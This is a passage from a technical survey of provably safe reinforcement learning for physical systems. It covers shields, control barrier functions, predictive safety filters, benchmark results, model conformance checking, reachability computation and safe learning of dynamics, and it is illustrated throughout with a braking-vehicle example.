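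The choice of correction also affects what the agent can do next. After projection, the vehicle is on the edge of its control invariant set, and only full braking passes the next check. If the filter replaces the proposal with full braking instead, the vehicle is travelling at 7.5 m/s with 11.6 metres left, and even full acceleration passes. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their experiments that a few projections in a row could leave the agent with very few safe actions.

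### Shields from temporal logic

When a system can be described by a finite number of situations, a program can compute the entire check in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), using shields, an idea from formal verification. The user writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). These operators let a rule span several steps, such as the rule in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) against choosing the same action in three consecutive states.

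Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open inlet valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow varies between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing it is

$$G\bigl((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\bigr),$$

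which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

The program then builds the shield as follows:

1. It translates the rules into an automaton, a finite diagram of states that keeps track of, for example, how long the valve has been closed.
2. The engineer supplies a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes roughly how the water level can change. It must allow everything the real tank can do, and it may allow more.
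3. The program combines the two into a game. At each turn the environment picks the next water level and the agent picks a valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. It deletes every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment could force the game into a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region.
5. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to the winning region whatever the environment does.

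The winning region is the finite counterpart of a control invariant set. For the tank, the shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve can add 6 litres before it may close again, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield is minimal only relative to the abstraction, so a rougher abstraction makes it block more. The game also counts as won if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield guarantees nothing after that.

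A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions (masking) or override an unsafe choice (replacement). With replacement, the agent may submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. Computing the shield took about 2 seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank. The car had to drive around a block without touching the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

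### Control barrier functions

Distance and speed vary continuously, and for systems of this kind engineers often build the check from a control barrier function, or CBF. This is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use a version for systems that act in discrete steps:

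$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

If $h$ starts at or above zero and every action meets this condition, $h$ never becomes negative. $h$ is a CBF only if every state in the safe set has at least one such action, which is the same requirement as in the induction.

The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. For the vehicle, the margin can be defined as $h = 2bd - v^2$, which is 60 at 16 metres and 10 m/s. With $\eta = 1$, the margin only has to stay above zero, so the limit on acceleration is 0.87 m/s² as before. With $\eta = 0.5$, at least 30 must remain after the step, so the vehicle has to brake at 1.85 m/s² or more. With $\eta = 0$, the margin may not shrink at all, which leaves only full braking. A small $\eta$ therefore makes the filter intervene earlier, while the margin is still large.

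CBFs are popular partly because the closest safe action is easy to compute when the action enters the dynamics linearly, as in $s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t$. Cheng and colleagues also take $h$ to be linear in the state, $h(s) = p^\top s + q$. The filter then looks for the smallest correction $u$ to the policy's proposal $a$:

$$\min_{u,\ \epsilon \ge 0}\ \lVert u \rVert^2 + K\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top\bigl[f(s) + g(s)(a+u)\bigr] + q \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s) - \epsilon,$$

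together with the limits of the motors or brakes. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic expression under linear conditions, and standard software can solve it at every step. The vehicle's own $h$ contains $v^2$ and so doesn't fit this form exactly, although with a single action the limit is still easy to calculate.

The slack $\epsilon$ covers the case in which no available action satisfies the condition. The filter may then violate the condition, but the very large weight $K$ keeps the violation as small as possible (Cheng and colleagues suggest values such as $10^{12}$). If the slack is zero everywhere in the safe set, the system never leaves that set. If the slack can be positive but never exceeds $\epsilon_{\max}$, the system stays in the larger set where $h \ge -\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $h$ could fall as low as $-10\,\epsilon_{\max}$. Cheng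 and colleagues learn part of the dynamics from data, so their guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

Finding a suitable $h$ is the difficult part. The vehicle's constraint is $d \ge 0$, but using the distance as the function, $h = d$, does not keep the vehicle safe. At 6 metres and 10 m/s with $\eta = 1$, full braking passes the check and leaves 1.6 metres. Half a second later no action passes, and the vehicle hits the wall. The function $2bd - v^2$ works because it includes the stopping distance, but somebody had to derive it from the dynamics. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make finding $h$ even harder. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists two weaknesses of strict CBF filters among the field's open problems: the quadratic program may have no solution, and the system may get stuck in a safe state without completing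 its task.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter needs only a small safe set in advance and works out the rest as it goes. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search at every step for a plan of $N$ actions that begins as close as possible to the policy's proposal $a$ and ends in a known control invariant set $M$:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a - a_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad s_i \text{ safe for all } i, \quad s_N \in M.$$

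If a plan exists that starts with the policy's proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. Otherwise the search returns the first action closest to the proposal from which the system can still reach $M$. The filter executes only that first action and searches again at the next step.

If a search fails after the previous one succeeded, the filter can follow the remaining $N-1$ actions of the old plan, which still lead to $M$. Once the system is inside $M$, a backup policy keeps it there. One successful search at the start is therefore enough for the proof by induction.

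For the vehicle, $M$ can simply be the set of states in which it stands still in front of the wall. The length of the plan then determines how much freedom the policy has. Four steps of half a second are just enough to stop from 10 m/s, so with $N = 4$ the filter requires full braking at once. With $N = 5$ the vehicle may coast for one step but not accelerate. With $N = 6$ it may accelerate at up to 0.87 m/s², the same limit as before. Longer plans don't raise this limit because the distance to the wall now determines it. If $M$ were the whole set with $v^2 \le 2bd$, a one-step plan would be enough. An engineer can therefore either compute a large safe set beforehand or have the filter search further ahead while the system runs.

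The guarantee is strict when every plan stays within the region where the model is exact. For models estimated from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints on the plan so that the real system can drift from it without breaking the original constraints. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for the entire run. In the later *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Solving it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

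### The filters in a common benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking in simulations of balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor (a four-propeller drone, here confined to a vertical plane) at a fixed point. All three filters used the same control invariant set, which accounted for random disturbances within known limits. The learning algorithms were TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 training steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

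No filtered agent violated a constraint. The proof guarantees this when disturbances stay within the limits the filter assumes, as they did in the simulation, so the experiment mainly confirms that the implementation was correct. The unfiltered agents violated constraints during training, even after their performance had levelled off. In 30 test runs of trained quadrotor policies without the filter, the violation rate was between 0.94 and 0.96 for TD3, SAC and continuous PPO. Discrete PPO had no violations, but nothing guarantees that this would continue.

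Replacement earned the highest reward on average across the five algorithms, but the ranking varies by algorithm. The table shows the mean reward of finished quadrotor policies for three of these algorithms, where values closer to zero are better. The replacement here is a random safe action.

| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
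| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Several of the gaps are no larger than the standard deviations, which reach 0.16 for the filtered agents in this table. Two low-dimensional tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex ones. A filter need not reduce the reward, since TD3 and continuous PPO did far better with any of the filters than without one.

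Replacement also intervened less often than projection. With SAC on the quadrotor, replacement changed 5 per cent of the trained policy's actions, while projection changed 52 per cent. Krasowski and colleagues found replacement the easiest method to implement for continuous actions and advise against projection unless a CBF or a predictive filter is already available. In their experience, small rounding errors could leave the projection without a solution, so it needed a backup policy. Masking worked well with discrete actions, but its continuous version gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

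### What the agent learns behind a filter

A filter changes the problem that the agent is solving. With replacement, the agent experiences the transition probabilities

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\[4pt] \sum_{\tilde a \in A_\varphi(s)} \psi(\tilde a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi(\tilde a \mid s)$ is the probability that the filter substitutes action $\tilde a$. The reward changes in the same way. In the vehicle example with full braking as the substitute, every proposal between 0.87 and 2 m/s² has the same effect as braking hard. The agent has no way of discovering that such an acceleration would cause a crash, and may even come to use it as a way of braking. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore insist that the shield remain active after training.

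The altered problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that converges on such problems also converges with a shield, as long as the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing substitutes does not change. It converges to the best policy for the system and shield together.

Each time the filter overrides a proposed action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from that step. Suppose the policy proposed full acceleration and the filter braked instead. The training data can pair the reward with the proposed acceleration, pair the reward minus a penalty with the proposed acceleration, pair the reward with the executed braking, or include both of the last two. Krasowski and colleagues tested all four options and found that recording only the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the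 fewest interventions.

Recording the executed action can produce a policy that still relies heavily on the filter, even though it seems the most accurate choice. When continuous PPO learned the quadrotor task this way with random replacement, the filter overrode 86 per cent of the finished policy's actions, compared with 10 per cent when PPO learned with the penalty. For discrete PPO the figures were 82 per cent and zero. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, which isn't true of the substituted actions. TD3 can learn from actions chosen in other ways and did not have this problem. The penalty also has drawbacks, because an agent may find an unintended way to avoid it, and it does not guarantee that the finished policy would be safe without the filter.

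Filters also affect exploration. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the accepted set, so the agent tries actions there far more often than those in the interior. Random replacement spreads them evenly over all the safe actions. Cheng and colleagues argue that only correcting actions does not guide exploration, since the policy can keep proposing unsafe ones. They therefore train a neural network to predict the filter's correction and add it to the proposal before the filter is applied. The quadratic program still checks the result, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

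In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, filtered agents learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to try. This may not hold for other tasks, since an unfiltered agent can learn about the dynamics from unsafe actions whose effects a filtered agent never observes.

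## What the dynamics model must get right

A safety filter protects the real machine only if its dynamics model is right in the respects that the proof relies on. In the earlier example, the vehicle was 16 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the filter assumed brakes of 5 m/s². It let the vehicle coast for half a second, because that left 11 metres and the vehicle needed only 10 to stop. If worn pads have reduced the real braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 metres. Even with full braking from that moment on, it reaches the wall at

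$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 11} \approx 3.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

The vehicle could still have stopped before the coasting step. The filter calculated correctly, and the proof by induction holds for a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s².

### What the proof assumes

Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. The usual form is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t, \qquad w_t \in W,$$

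where $f$ is the engineer's best description of the system and the set $W$ is the disturbance bound, which limits how far reality can depart from $f$. The model can be much simpler than the machine, provided that $W$ is large enough to cover the difference. That includes whatever the engineer does not know about the system, as well as random variation. If no such model is available, Krasowski and colleagues conclude, provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable.

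A model can have accurate numbers and still leave something out. Suppose the brakes deliver 5 m/s² as modelled, but only after 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s the vehicle covers another 3 metres during that delay, so it needs 13 metres to stop and crashes after the same coasting step. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report a subtler case from Safety Gym. Their filter assumed that a stopped robot is safe. But in one task the robot had to press the correct button, and a button could become the wrong one at the moment of contact, so stopping on it did not keep the robot safe. They left the buttons out of the filter, and the filtered robot still incurred costs for pressing wrong ones.

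Measurement errors use up part of the safety margin. If the vehicle's sensors can be off by up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s, the filter has to check the worst combination, which raises the required distance from 10 metres to about 10.9. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. Brakes that fade as they heat up violate this assumption unless the model includes their temperature or the disturbance bound is wide enough to cover hot brakes.

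Many CBF methods also need the action to enter the dynamics linearly, because the quadratic program described earlier relies on it. A drone whose thrust grows with the square of the rotor command does not meet this condition. Treating the squared command as the action solves the problem here, but such a substitution isn't always available. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) name this requirement as a main restriction of the method by Cheng and colleagues.

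### The price of caution

An engineer who suspects worn brakes can design the filter for any $b$ of at least 3.5 m/s². This restores the guarantee for a vehicle whose real brakes deliver 4 m/s², but the filter must now allow 14.3 metres for stopping from 10 m/s. At 16 metres, it therefore rejects coasting and requires immediate braking of at least 2.2 m/s². If the brakes are perfect, the vehicle could have stopped in 10 metres, so the filter slowed it down unnecessarily early. To allow for ice, with $b$ as low as 1 m/s², the filter would have to keep 50 metres free.

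A disturbance bound that is too small is easier to detect than one that is too large. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes both errors for methods that estimate a model's parameters from data under an assumed error bound. If the bound is too small, there may be no parameters that fit the data, which reveals the mistake. If it is too large, far too many models fit. A filter built on such a bound stays safe but becomes restrictive, and nothing in the data shows that the caution was unnecessary.

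### Checking a model against recorded behaviour

Conformance checking replaces guesses about the bound with measurements. For a limit that the system must never cross, the relevant property is reachset conformance. At every time step $k$, and for every starting state and sequence of inputs, the set of outputs that the real system can produce must lie inside the set that the model can produce:

$$\mathcal{Y}_k(\text{real system}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(\text{model}).$$

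Lützow and Althoff note that this is both necessary and sufficient for safety results to carry over from the model to the machine.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start from a given model and proceed in three steps:

1. They record runs of the real system, with the planned starting state and inputs for each.
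2. For each run, they calculate how the model's possible outputs depend on the widths of its uncertainty sets, such as the range of the motor torque or the sensor noise.
3. They choose the widths that make the sets of possible outputs as small as possible while still containing every recorded measurement. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

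For the vehicle there is only one width to choose, the lower limit on $b$. Suppose 99 recorded stops gave decelerations between 4.2 and 5.1 m/s². The tightest model that fits has $b \ge 4.2$, but this does not prove that the next stop will be at least as strong. If the stops are independent and conditions stay the same, each of the 100 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the next one falls below the limit with a probability of about 1 in 100. Lützow and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With $d$ adjustable widths and $n$ recorded runs, the chance that a new run falls outside the model is at most

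$$\frac{d}{n+1}$$

on average over possible data sets. Reducing it to one in a million for the vehicle would take about a million stops, and the guarantee would still be probabilistic.

For a pendulum with five adjustable widths, 500 recorded runs were enough to state with over 99.9999 per cent confidence that the model covers at least 95 per cent of new runs. Covering 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. With measured data from an industrial robot arm and 200 recorded test cases, the model reproduced 98 per cent of unseen cases on average. These are good results for a model, but a filter that relies on it has no strict guarantee in the remaining cases. If the sensors are noisy, the figures apply to the measured values, not the true ones.

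The theorem further requires that the recorded runs come from the same distribution as later runs, and Lützow and colleagues state that it does not hold under changed operating conditions. This requirement is hard to meet in reinforcement learning because the agent changes the conditions as it learns. A policy that learns to corner faster takes the vehicle into states that were rare in the recordings, and the coverage figure is little evidence about those states.

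The kind of conformance a model needs depends on the rule being enforced. A model can contain every measurement at each separate time step but still fail to reproduce any complete run. In the simulated pendulum and quadrotor experiments, models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen runs from beginning to end. These models are adequate for a rule such as "never hit the wall". A shield that enforces temporal logic rules spanning several steps, like the one for the water tank, generally needs trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs.

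Engineers can also deliberately look for disagreement between a model and its implementation. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) treats conformance testing as a search over starting conditions and inputs for the case in which the two differ most. Such a search finds faults sooner than random recordings would, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is accurate, since a worse case may lie between the ones tested.

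Contact is particularly difficult because a robot arm's dynamics change abruptly when it touches a table. A single disturbance bound for both free motion and contact would have to be very wide. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) therefore splits each recorded run where the contact changes and establishes conformance separately for each part.

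A machine can also change after the data for its model were recorded. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied reachset conformance to a real automotive brake system on a test bench. When a supplier replaces a part, their approach first enlarges the uncertainty sets as a precaution and later recalibrates them with new measurements, so engineers do not have to rebuild the model. They also prove that conformant models of separate components form a conformant model of the whole when connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A system with four components that each come in five versions therefore needs 20 component analyses instead of 625 tests of complete systems. Engineers must still judge how large the first enlargement should be, because they have no measurements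 of the new part yet.

### Detecting a wrong model during use

Since no finite set of records can prove the bound, it makes sense to keep checking it while the machine runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) combine a formally verified model with runtime monitors. One monitor checks whether the proof covers the proposed action. Another checks whether each observed change of state is possible under the model. As long as the observations fit the model, the agent may choose only verified actions, and the proof applies. When they do not fit, the agent stops pursuing reward and tries to return to states that the model describes correctly, but the proof does not guarantee safety during that return.

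A monitor can only react to a discrepancy that has already appeared. While the vehicle with worn brakes is coasting, it moves exactly as the model predicts. The first half-second of full braking exposes the error by lowering its speed by 2 m/s instead of the predicted 2.5 m/s. By then the vehicle is 6.5 metres from the wall at 8 m/s and needs 8 metres to stop. If it had tested its brakes 50 metres away, the same observation would have come in time. Monitors are therefore most useful for errors that show up while some safety margin remains, such as a gradual loss of braking power over many trips.

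### Perception and other agents

An error limit of half a metre is plausible for a distance sensor aimed at a wall, but much less so for a camera that has to recognise pedestrians. The camera can miss a person altogether, and a small margin can't compensate for that. Obstacles can also hide one another. A filter can allow for this by assuming that something may be moving in every hidden area, but its predictions then cover more space, so it rejects more actions.

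Thumm and colleagues avoided the problem in their Safety Gym experiments by giving the filter the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy received only simulated laser measurements. Their filtered agents had no collisions, and they describe this as the first provably safe result on the benchmark. The result shows that the filter works when perception is perfect, which is a large assumption for a robot that has to navigate with its own sensors. Their model also only approximates how a physical robot would move.

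People and other vehicles add uncertainty that no measurement can remove, because they make their own decisions. Filters of this type usually assume a maximum speed and calculate everywhere a person could be. At 1.6 m/s, a person could be anywhere within 0.8 metres of their current position after half a second, and within 3.2 metres after two seconds. The second area is sixteen times larger, so a robot that needs two seconds to stop has to keep far more space free than one that needs half a second.

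A hard constraint against all collisions is often impossible to satisfy. For example, a car standing at a red light cannot prevent another car from driving into it. According to Krasowski and colleagues, practical systems therefore often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety. Under legal safety, an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest if a collision occurs. Thumm and colleagues likewise used a complete stop as the safe state in their robot-arm experiments, in line with an industrial robot standard.

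This weaker standard makes a proof possible and is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it requires the model to contain traffic rules as well as physics. A claim of "zero violations" under it also does not mean zero accidents, because people around a legally safe car can still be hurt. A stationary car in the middle of a motorway, for example, might satisfy a naive version of passive safety while creating a serious hazard.

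### The cost of computing a safe set

Even a perfect model does not directly tell the filter which states are safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates this by working backwards from the unsafe states. Let $\ell(s)$ be the present safety margin, for example the distance to the wall. The method looks for a value $V(s)$, the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. In discrete time,

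$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a \min_{w \in W} V\bigl(f(s,a)+w\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

A program can start with $V = \ell$ on a grid of states and apply this equation until the values stop changing. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the largest control invariant set, apart from errors due to the grid. In continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

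The procedure works for almost any dynamics and any shape of safe set, but the grid becomes unmanageable as the number of state variables grows. With 100 values for each variable, the vehicle's two variables need 10,000 grid points. A quadrotor confined to a vertical plane has six variables and needs $10^{12}$ points, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A drone that moves freely in space typically has twelve variables and needs $10^{24}$ points. *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) therefore classifies systems with more than six dimensions as high-dimensional.

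One method compresses the full state into a few numbers. It simulates an approximate model from many starting states, records which ones a corrective controller can bring back to safety, and learns a simplified state that separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. It then updates the result with observations of the real system. The compression makes the calculation feasible for a quadcopter, but safe and unsafe full states can map to the same simplified state. The method therefore only estimates the probability of safety, and it switches to the corrective controller when the estimate falls to a chosen threshold.

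Set-based methods keep the full state but restrict the shapes they work with. A common choice is the zonotope, the set of all points

$$c + \lambda_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1,$$

with a centre $c$ and fixed vectors $g_i$. In two dimensions this is a polygon that is symmetric about its centre. In twelve dimensions, a zonotope with 20 vectors takes only 252 numbers to store, whereas a description of the same set by its flat faces, using the formula in Lützow and Althoff, can require more than 300,000 inequalities. A program can push such a set through linear dynamics quickly. When the real set has a curved boundary, as $v^2 = 2bd$ does, a zonotope cannot match it exactly, and the method has to include some states that the system cannot reach or leave out some that are safe.

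Nonlinear dynamics add to the excess. In one quadrotor experiment, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff found that allowing for the error of a linear approximation enlarged the model's sets by 7 to 30 per cent. For the robot arm, the same allowance sometimes grew without limit over several steps because friction changes abruptly near zero speed.

Using a CBF avoids computing the whole set, but someone must write down a suitable function, and the limits of the motors or brakes make this hard. Zhao and colleagues describe a standard recipe that combines the distance to an obstacle with that distance's rates of change. The recipe always leaves a safe action if the available force is unlimited, but with real actuators its coefficients need careful tuning to ensure this.

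Their implicit safe set algorithm partly automates this step. It needs only a black-box simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action, not the equations of motion. A design rule sets the coefficients from the limits on speed, acceleration and turning, and the filter then queries the simulator to find a safe action close to the policy's action. In Safety Gym the algorithm had no violations and earned about 95 per cent of the reward of leading safe learning methods. Although the abstract calls the algorithm "model-free", the proof relies on the simulator and assumes it is exact. The design rule also applies only to robots that avoid collisions in a plane, and it assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the robot can achieve any combination of acceleration and turning rate within the limits.

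### Neural approximations of reachability

A neural network can store $V$ without a grid. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2021) trained a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states, so the computation required depends more on how complicated the solution is than on the number of variables. They applied it to problems with nine and ten state variables, which are too many for a grid to be practical. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) improved the training by supplying approximate solutions from a planning algorithm, and reported results for a quadrotor with 13 variables and an artificial test system with 40.

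The proof no longer holds after this change, because a network that nearly satisfies the equation at the sampled states can still be wrong elsewhere, and a small error near the boundary is enough to label an unsafe state as safe. Later work restores part of the guarantee by statistical testing. The program draws states at random from the supposed safe set, simulates each of them, and shrinks the set if it finds violations. If about 13,800 independent draws from a fixed set produce no violation, one can be 99.9999 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the set is unsafe. However, any unsafe states that remain probably lie near the boundary, and a filter that projects actions keeps sending the agent there. The test also uses the same dynamics model as the training, so it detects errors in the network but not in the model.

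### Reducing needless interventions

Some interventions result from how the policy and the filter interact, and engineers can reduce these without changing the disturbance bound. In the robot-arm experiments by Thumm and colleagues, each policy action lasted several control steps. At every control step, the filter checked whether the arm could follow the action for one more step and then stop safely. Checking only one step ahead gives the policy a lot of freedom, but the arm can begin an action and then have to brake abruptly partway through. The filter intervened in 2.5 per cent of the policy's steps, or about ten times in a full run of 400.

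An obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for each intervention, which helped in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. Thumm and colleagues found the size of the penalty hard to set. On a Safety Gym task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while with 0.1 the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else and its reward collapsed. They also trained the arm with a cost budget for interventions, using the controller by Stooke and colleagues, but it did not learn a useful policy that needed fewer interventions.

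Checking the entire action and a subsequent stop in advance worked better. If the check fails, the program either draws random alternatives until one passes or looks for a reachable point close to the original target. Both versions cut interventions on the robot arm by a factor of ten, to about 0.25 per cent of steps. Random replacement did not reduce reward there, while searching for a nearby point reduced it slightly. In Safety Gym, random replacement was less effective because it often failed to find an action that passed.

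The original filter still checks every control step, so these changes neither weaken the guarantee nor make the filter less cautious. If the model allows for people who move faster than anyone in the building ever does, the arm will still stay farther from everyone than necessary.

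## Learning the dynamics while staying safe

If an engineer fixes the disturbance bound in advance, it has to cover every way the machine might behave, and the filter stays equally cautious permanently. An agent can instead use its own data to narrow the bound. It starts with a rough model and wide error intervals, acts in a way that is safe under every model inside them, and shrinks the intervals as measurements arrive. This greatly reduces the dependence on a model supplied in advance, but the guarantee is only probabilistic, because intervals estimated from noisy data can be wrong.

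Suppose the vehicle's braking deceleration $b$ is constant, but each test stop measures it with some noise. The one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on $b$ rises from 4.2 m/s² after 10 tests to 4.75 m/s² after 100, so the stopping distance that the filter must reserve at 10 m/s falls from 11.9 metres to 10.5. In the earlier example, coasting for half a second left the vehicle 11 metres from the wall. The filter would reject that action after 10 tests but accept it after 100.

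Even after 100 tests, there is a 5 per cent chance that the bound is false, because the extra tests made it tighter but no more reliable. If it is false, it is wrong for every stop, not just one in twenty. If the real value is 4.6, for example, a policy that always drives up to the limit hits the wall every time. When a program recalculates the bound after each test, each new bound could also be false, so the probability that all of them are true is lower than 95 per cent.

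### Two early designs

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used a learned model that is much simpler than a full description of the dynamics. Their safety layer predicts only how a safety-relevant quantity $c$, such as the temperature of a motor, responds to the next action:

$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + g(s_t)^\top a_t.$$

A neural network supplies the vector $g(s)$, and it learns from runs with random actions before the policy starts training. If the prediction exceeds the limit $\bar c$, the layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

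$$a^{\varphi} = a - \max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - \bar c}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right) g(s).$$

This formula is exact when at most one constraint is active, and it takes almost no time to compute. However, the prediction has no error bound, so the layer cannot distinguish reliable corrections from unreliable ones. The prediction also covers only one step, so the layer has the same flaw as a barrier function that uses only the distance to the wall.

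Cheng and colleagues added error intervals a year later. They kept an engineer's nominal model and learned only the remaining error $e(s)$, for which a statistical model gives a mean $\mu_e$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Their filter inserts the worst plausible error into the control barrier condition:

$$p^\top\bigl[f(s)+g(s)a+\mu_e(s)\bigr] - k_\delta\,|p|^\top\sigma_e(s) + q \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s).$$

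The factor $k_\delta$ sets the confidence level. As data accumulate, $\sigma_e$ shrinks and the filter permits more actions. The learned term depends on the state but not on the action, so it cannot properly represent brakes that respond more weakly than the nominal model predicts. The method still needs a nominal model and a suitable barrier function.

### Error intervals that hold everywhere

The statistical model in this work is usually a Gaussian process. It predicts an unknown function on the assumption that nearby inputs give similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel, $k(z,z')$, specifies how similar. For a new state and action $z$, the prediction and its variance are

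$$\mu(z) = \mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ contains the measured outcomes, $\mathbf{k}$ the kernel values between $z$ and each recorded point, $K$ the kernel values between pairs of recorded points, and $\sigma_w^2$ the noise variance. The predictive variance is small close to the data and returns to its prior value far away.

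A safety proof needs more than a good interval at one point. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, require a calibrated model, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state, every action and every round of learning $n$ at once. This deals with the problem of repeated bounds in the braking example, but it makes the intervals much wider. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

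$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\bigl(\Gamma_n + 1 + \ln(m/\delta)\bigr)},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables and $B$ is a known limit on how complicated the dynamics are. $\Gamma_n$ measures how much the data could have revealed so far, and it grows with the number of measurements. For four state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 3.3 at the start and 10.5 once $\Gamma_n$ reaches 50. An ordinary 95 per cent interval uses a factor of about 2.

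With a calibrated model, learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent starts with a set of plausible models and at least one policy that is safe under all of them.
2. It runs a safe policy and records what happens.
3. It updates the intervals and discards every model that falls outside them.
4. It works out which policies are safe under the worst remaining model, and chooses one for the next round.

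Because the set of models can only shrink, the set of safe policies can only grow. But it may not grow in a useful direction if the agent pursues only reward. Hard braking brings the vehicle no reward, so an agent that maximises reward might always brake gently and never learn how well the brakes work. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, therefore divides learning into two stages. For a fixed number of runs, it ignores the reward and picks the safe policy whose runs pass through the most uncertain states and actions. After that, it maximises reward within the enlarged set of safe policies.

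Earlier methods listed the safe policies explicitly, which worked on real machines but only for controllers with a few adjustable numbers. ActSafe's theory defines the set through distances between policies. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set has enough budget to spare:
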